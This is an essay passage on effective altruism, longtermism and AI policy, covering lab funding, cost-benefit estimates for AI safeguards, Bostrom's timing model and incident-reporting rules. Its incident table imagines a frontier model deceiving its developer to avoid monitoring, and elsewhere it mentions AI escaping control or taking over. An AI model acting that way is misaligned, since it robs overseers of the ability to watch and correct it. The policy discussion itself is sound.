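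In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model after it seemed too dangerous in testing, according to an editorial from The Economist in the Hindustan Times. A company that was only pretending to worry in order to boost sales would have had good reason to release the model.

### Did effective altruists speed up the race?

The same editorial asserts that effective altruists probably accelerated AI by helping to start more laboratories, but gives no evidence. There is some.

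Musk, Altman and a group of engineers announced OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control AI alone. Effective altruists did not found the company, but Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. The grant was far smaller than the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, but it made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI says it received in total, which kept it going before investors arrived.

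The movement's role in Anthropic was much larger. Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million from investors including Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million. About $500 million of that came from FTX, his fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange, which therefore provided roughly 70% of Anthropic's early capital. Google and Amazon invested heavily later, when Anthropic already had a model to show them.

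These investments could have sped up the race. For example, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, and regarded this work as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which followed instructions. Christiano has argued that developers could have built a similar product by other means.

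The other episode is the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI had rushed it out a year earlier after staff heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back to avoid speeding up the AI race. If the report is right, Anthropic helped start the rush it was trying to avoid, even though it had held Claude back.

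Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious people build it. It also argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a leading company can set standards for others. It can cite the policy it published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published comparable policies.

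Cremer and Kemp had criticised this way of thinking two years earlier. They argued that researchers on existential risk treat technological progress as unstoppable and conclude that the only choice left is to develop safer technologies first. They saw little evidence for this and gave a counterexample. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody stood to make a fortune from changing the weather. But people who help build a technology because they are sure others will build it anyway make that outcome more likely. Many longtermists have since begun calling for AI development to pause or slow down.

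Nobody can measure how much difference the movement made. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI might have run short of money in 2018, or Musk might have taken it over, as he proposed that year. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster or more careful. Google had already published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Effective altruists probably brought the present race forward, perhaps by months. A longtermist would say that speed matters less than whether the leading companies are more careful than those that would have taken their place, but nobody can observe that either.

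### Elected politicians and official guardians

Defenders of the movement answer the critique of its power by pointing out that philanthropists fund every side of politics. Gebru's institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations, including those two, promised $500 million over five years for work on making AI serve people, much of it close to the concerns of AI ethics. That averages $100 million a year, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI and biosecurity in 2025. The movement's opponents therefore have wealthy patrons too, though less wealthy ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists are uniquely sinister, but it doesn't answer a voter who objects to any rich people choosing the agenda.

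A better reply is that future people have no voice in ordinary politics. A minister who faces an election in two years gains little from preventing a disaster thirty years away. If longtermists stopped speaking up, future generations would have fewer advocates, and living voters would still decide everything for them. One commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper left out how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy.

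Cremer and Kemp propose putting policies on existential risk before *citizens' assemblies*, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform groups of experts, and note that assemblies on climate change have recommended stronger measures than governments had adopted. Their argument assumes that ordinary people would be more cautious about AI than its developers, and polls so far support that assumption. But an assembly still consists only of living people. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba tried to address this problem by asking some residents to take part in planning discussions as if they were living in 2060. They tended to favour more ambitious plans than residents who spoke for themselves.

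A country can also appoint an official guardian for future people. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to consider the long-term effects of their actions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner can examine how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to, and it must publish its response.

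The commissioner's best-known intervention was against the Welsh government's plan for a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, which would have cost about £1.4 billion and crossed protected wetlands. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the plan was incompatible with the Act. A public inquiry still recommended the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, and said the cost alone would have been enough. Howe may have helped make the environmental argument respectable inside government, but she can't take credit for the whole decision.

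The commissioner has no veto and cannot fine anyone. The courts have not made up for these limits. In a case about a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners rely on the Act because its duties were too general for judicial review. Offices with stronger powers have not always lasted. Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2008, with power to investigate complaints and challenge environmental damage, but in 2012 a new constitution reduced the post to a deputy of the general ombudsman.

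Officials appointed to represent future generations have a mandate from a legislature, published duties and a fixed term, so living citizens can find out what they did and press for someone better. They know no more than Bostrom or MacAskill about what people will want in a thousand years. Their work has mostly concerned roads, housing, health and the environment over a few decades. A commissioner for Wales has no authority over an AI company in San Francisco. No parliament has yet given a guardian of future generations power over the training of AI models.

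## Do AI safeguards need a longtermist argument?

AI safeguards don't need a longtermist argument if people alive today already have enough reason to want them. Many supporters of AI safety think they do. We can check this with the same calculations that governments use to evaluate policies on road safety and air pollution.

### A sum that counts only Americans

About 340 million people live in the United States. Suppose a disaster would kill all of them, and a safeguard lowers the chance of that disaster by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard saves 34,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value a life saved at around $10 million when they decide whether a regulation is worth its cost, so it would be worth paying up to $340 billion for the safeguard. This sum leaves out foreigners and everyone born later.

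The $10 million is what economists call the *value of a statistical life*, and it is not a judgement of what a person is worth. They estimate it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, or by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

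The answer depends heavily on how large the risk is. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical law that removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. Each long-range estimate is divided evenly among the decades it covers.

| Estimate of the risk | Risk per decade | American lives saved, in expectation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10% in a century | 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
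| Median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 136,000 | $1.4 trillion |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 17,000 | $170 billion |
| An imaginary sceptic | 0.001% | 340 | $3.4 billion |
| A much stronger sceptic | 0.00001% | 3.4 | $34 million |

If the law cost $1 billion over the decade, it would be worth having for anyone who put the risk above about 1 in 340,000. A slowdown that cost $300 billion would be worth it only if the risk were above about 0.09%, so the median expert should accept it and the median superforecaster should not. Both results assume that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, which nobody has shown for any AI law. The doubts about extinction probabilities also apply here.

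AI safety spending passes a government's cost-benefit test much more easily than the test effective altruists set themselves. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of good AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that work saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. This is about three times their figure for bednets, so a donor who ignored future people should buy bednets instead. But 3,400 of those expected lives are American, and the US government would value them at $34 billion. On these numbers, a government can justify spending $1 billion on AI safety without longtermism.

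### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have done a fuller version of this sum. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask what the US government should spend over ten years to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their calculation has five steps:

1. *The risk.* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade.
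2. *The danger to one American.* A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. *The cost.* A package of measures would cost less than $400 billion. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety.
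4. *The effect.* They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
5. *The value.* That reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies give less weight to later benefits, and discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

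The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life saved and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This explains what a 1-in-1,000 reduction in risk means but isn't evidence for it. On their cautious valuation, the $400 billion package breaks even only if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 1,600. If the true risk were ten times lower and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about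 $65 billion, far less than the cost.

The case for the AI part of the package is stronger because that part is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it, while pandemic measures account for nearly all the rest. By their method, $10 billion for AI is worth spending even if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 65,000. However, Ord's 10% is the chance of an *existential* catastrophe, which includes outcomes such as a permanent loss of control in which most people survive. Treating the full 10% as a risk of mass death makes the danger to living people look larger than his estimate implies.

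Unlike the AI measures, the pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley were both close to the network whose case they examine. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which researches longtermism. But Jones (2025), an economist from outside the network, reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth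 $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios he models, Jones finds that a country could justify spending at least 1% of its output every year on reducing AI risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year, roughly 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI and biosecurity in 2026. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His result also depends on how effective the spending is, and it would be hard to spend $300 billion a year well in a field with so few trained researchers.

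### How much longtermism a democracy can use

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument justifies sacrifices too extreme for it to guide a democratic government. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept almost any sacrifice for a slightly lower risk of extinction. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from mildly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, it could cut pensions, medical care and parks, but voters would soon remove a government that tried.

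They therefore want longtermists to ask governments, in private lobbying as well as in public, only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They leave longtermism one role, because such a test can include what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments. The US Justice Department, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists persuaded Americans to pay an average of $5 a year for projects that mainly benefit future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

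Some people may be open to persuasion. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that almost wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents were answering a thought experiment, however, and did not have to pay anything.

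Shulman and Thornley claim that this modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because later measures achieve less than earlier ones. In their example, the risk from engineered pathogens is 1%, and either safer research or an early-warning system would halve it to 0.5%. But if a government has already built the warning system, safer research lowers the risk only from 0.5% to 0.25%. The reasoning is sound for measures that overlap like this, but it doesn't show that returns fall off just where further measures start to fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley also give no estimate of the risk that would remain.

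### Alexander's argument from short timelines

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists and effective altruists, argued for leaving longtermism out of the case for AI safeguards in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (2022). He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore live to see it, and AI that did not share human aims might kill them and everyone they know. Alexander saw little point in first asking such people to care about the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias makes the same point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published on Slow Boring.

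Alexander also looked for cases where a longtermist and a thoughtful person with shorter horizons would disagree. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only living people should be indifferent, while a longtermist should choose the chance to prevent the war. He admitted that he had to invent the certain cure for poverty to make the numbers match, and he doubted that such choices often arise.

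His argument depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it were 150 years away, nobody now alive would die in an AI takeover, and the case for preparing would rest on concern for people not yet born. As the expected date moves closer, the two groups have more reason to want the same thing. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 within months of his post, and MacAskill has also come to take short timelines seriously. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is another reason to want better containment and outside checks, and it doesn't depend on any forecast.

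MacAskill replied under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that the agreement between the two groups is fragile. He preferred to promote a goal, protecting future generations, because people who have learned only to fear AI may draw other conclusions when circumstances change. He gave three examples:

- They may ignore the danger that developers solve the technical problem and someone then uses AI to lock in bad values.
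- If progress in AI slows, they may lose interest instead of turning to the next threat.
- They may notice how much AI could do for them personally, judge the risk small by comparison and demand that companies go faster.

Progress has not slowed since 2022. But in 2026 Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to make human extinction a subject of research, published a paper showing how strong the reasoning behind the last example can be.

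### How long should living people wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that very advanced medicine might prevent.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

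A more realistic model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work lowers it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The best delay in years is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. The table gives some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

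| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense for living people only if the risk is high and safety research makes steady but not rapid progress. Someone who values later years less should wait longer. A discount rate of 3% a year raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom suggests finishing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before wide use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to study.

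Speed and caution benefit different people. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and the poor have less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old can more easily wait. Binder (2021) argues in an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that selfish people should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole, so better safety techniques might tempt a developer to launch sooner.

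Bostrom says his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supports no particular policy and omits other important considerations. The paper has still angered people who share his fears. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats it as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, although in the model older people have more to gain from haste. A critic commenting on the paper objected that a sum of life-years leaves out things living people value, such as the world not ending, and predicted that others would quote the paper as a case for speed.

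That objection is strong. Most parents would refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of killing their children, however much it raised average life expectancy. The 97% limit also depends on a cure for ageing that nobody has produced. But the basic trade-off remains under milder assumptions, and the two views resolve it very differently. In Bostrom's model, a month's delay lowers living people's chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, so a month of extra tests is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counts future people, so on its view a far smaller reduction in risk would justify a far longer delay.

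Few of the safeguards that governments have adopted raise this problem. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, for example, hardly delay AI development. The trade-off matters for a long pause or a ban. Supporters of those measures who argue only from the interests of people alive today must show that the risk is high and that the extra time would lower it.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could fail to improve safety. Development might move to less careful countries or into military projects, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. He considers it less risky for the leading developer to use some of its lead for safety work, but notes that any lead is now only a few months.

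### Refuges and near-extinction

The two views also differ on how to prepare for a catastrophe that nobody prevents. A *refuge* is a shelter with enough people, supplies and equipment to rebuild civilisation. If a refuge holds 10,000 Americans and has a 1% chance of saving them during the next decade, it saves 100 expected lives, worth $1 billion at $10 million each. A longtermist might pay many times that, because 10,000 survivors could have billions of descendants. Shulman and Thornley would rely on voters' generosity for this kind of project.

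Nuclear war shows the difference between extinction and a disaster that kills most people. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, since survivors would probably recover. A treaty that removed a tenth of both risks would cut the chance of a war that might kill billions by 0.5 percentage points, but existential risk by only 0.01 points. Measured by existential risk alone, an AI law that cut that risk by 0.5 points would be worth 50 times as much as the treaty. To people who count only those alive today, the two would be about equally valuable if the disasters killed the same number.

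In practice the gap is probably smaller. Shulman and Thornley point out that a nuclear war could leave survivors more exposed to other existential threats. People can also think extinction is especially bad without being longtermists in the usual sense. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests we also owe something to the past, because the generation that let humanity die out would squander what thousands of earlier generations handed down.

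### Proposals for shared ground

Advocates of AI safety and AI ethics may be able to cooperate on safeguards they want for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, suggests that the two communities choose policies that serve both without settling their disagreement. The paper borrows the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement* from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges and citizens often agree on a particular decision while disagreeing about the principle behind it. For example, two people may agree to protect a forest, one for its beauty and the other for its timber.

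Such an agreement lasts only as long as the policy serves both sides. If a government could fund only one inspector, the allies would have to decide whether she should examine hiring software or tests for bioweapons, and their different reasons for supporting the policy would matter again.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that harms AI already causes could make other catastrophes more likely, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. For example, false information spread with AI could weaken trust in health officials, and a later pandemic could then kill more people. This gives longtermists a reason to work on disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power. But each link in such a chain is hard to measure, and the argument works less well for some injustices. Someone wrongly refused a loan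 by a bank has a complaint whether or not the refusal makes extinction more likely.

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural* (2023), Thorin Bristow and two colleagues argued that the picture of two camps misrepresents a community whose members hold many combinations of views, and that repeating it encourages people to treat each other as opponents. Roytburg and Miller's study partly supports them, since many of the authors it covered had worked on both subjects. A more accurate picture would make some quarrels less bitter, but people would still compete for limited places at summits and limited time in committees.

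### Incident reporting as a test

A duty to report AI incidents ought to be easy to agree on. AI ethics researchers want to know whom a system has harmed so that victims can seek redress. AI safety researchers want early warning of models that escape control, and a longtermist can support the duty for the same reason. An official who has never heard of longtermism can compare the duty with aircraft accident reporting.

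Agreeing becomes harder once someone has to define an incident. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, while the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* by the resulting harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The table applies both definitions to three imaginary cases.

| Case | Does it count in California? | Does it count under the EU's definition? |
|---|---|---|
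| A frontier model helps an attacker kill 60 people with a pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it | Usually not, because no harm has followed |
| Hiring software illegally rejects women | No | Yes, if it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights |

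Stix and Maas's method would lead to a law that covered all three cases, with each side accepting the other's entry on the list. This bargain is realistic because adding a category to a form is easy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument would help less, since nobody could tell which biased decisions made a catastrophe more likely. The approach Bristow and colleagues recommend would help with the drafting, because people would have to say which clauses they objected to instead of which camp they belonged to.

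Some disagreements would remain. Legislators can easily identify the large companies that develop frontier models, but thousands of employers use hiring software, and many would not know that it had discriminated. People who want redress need public reports, while security specialists may want to keep the details of a dangerous flaw secret until the developer has fixed it. A law could set different deadlines and publication rules for each kind of incident, and legislators would not have to agree on the value of the far future to write it.
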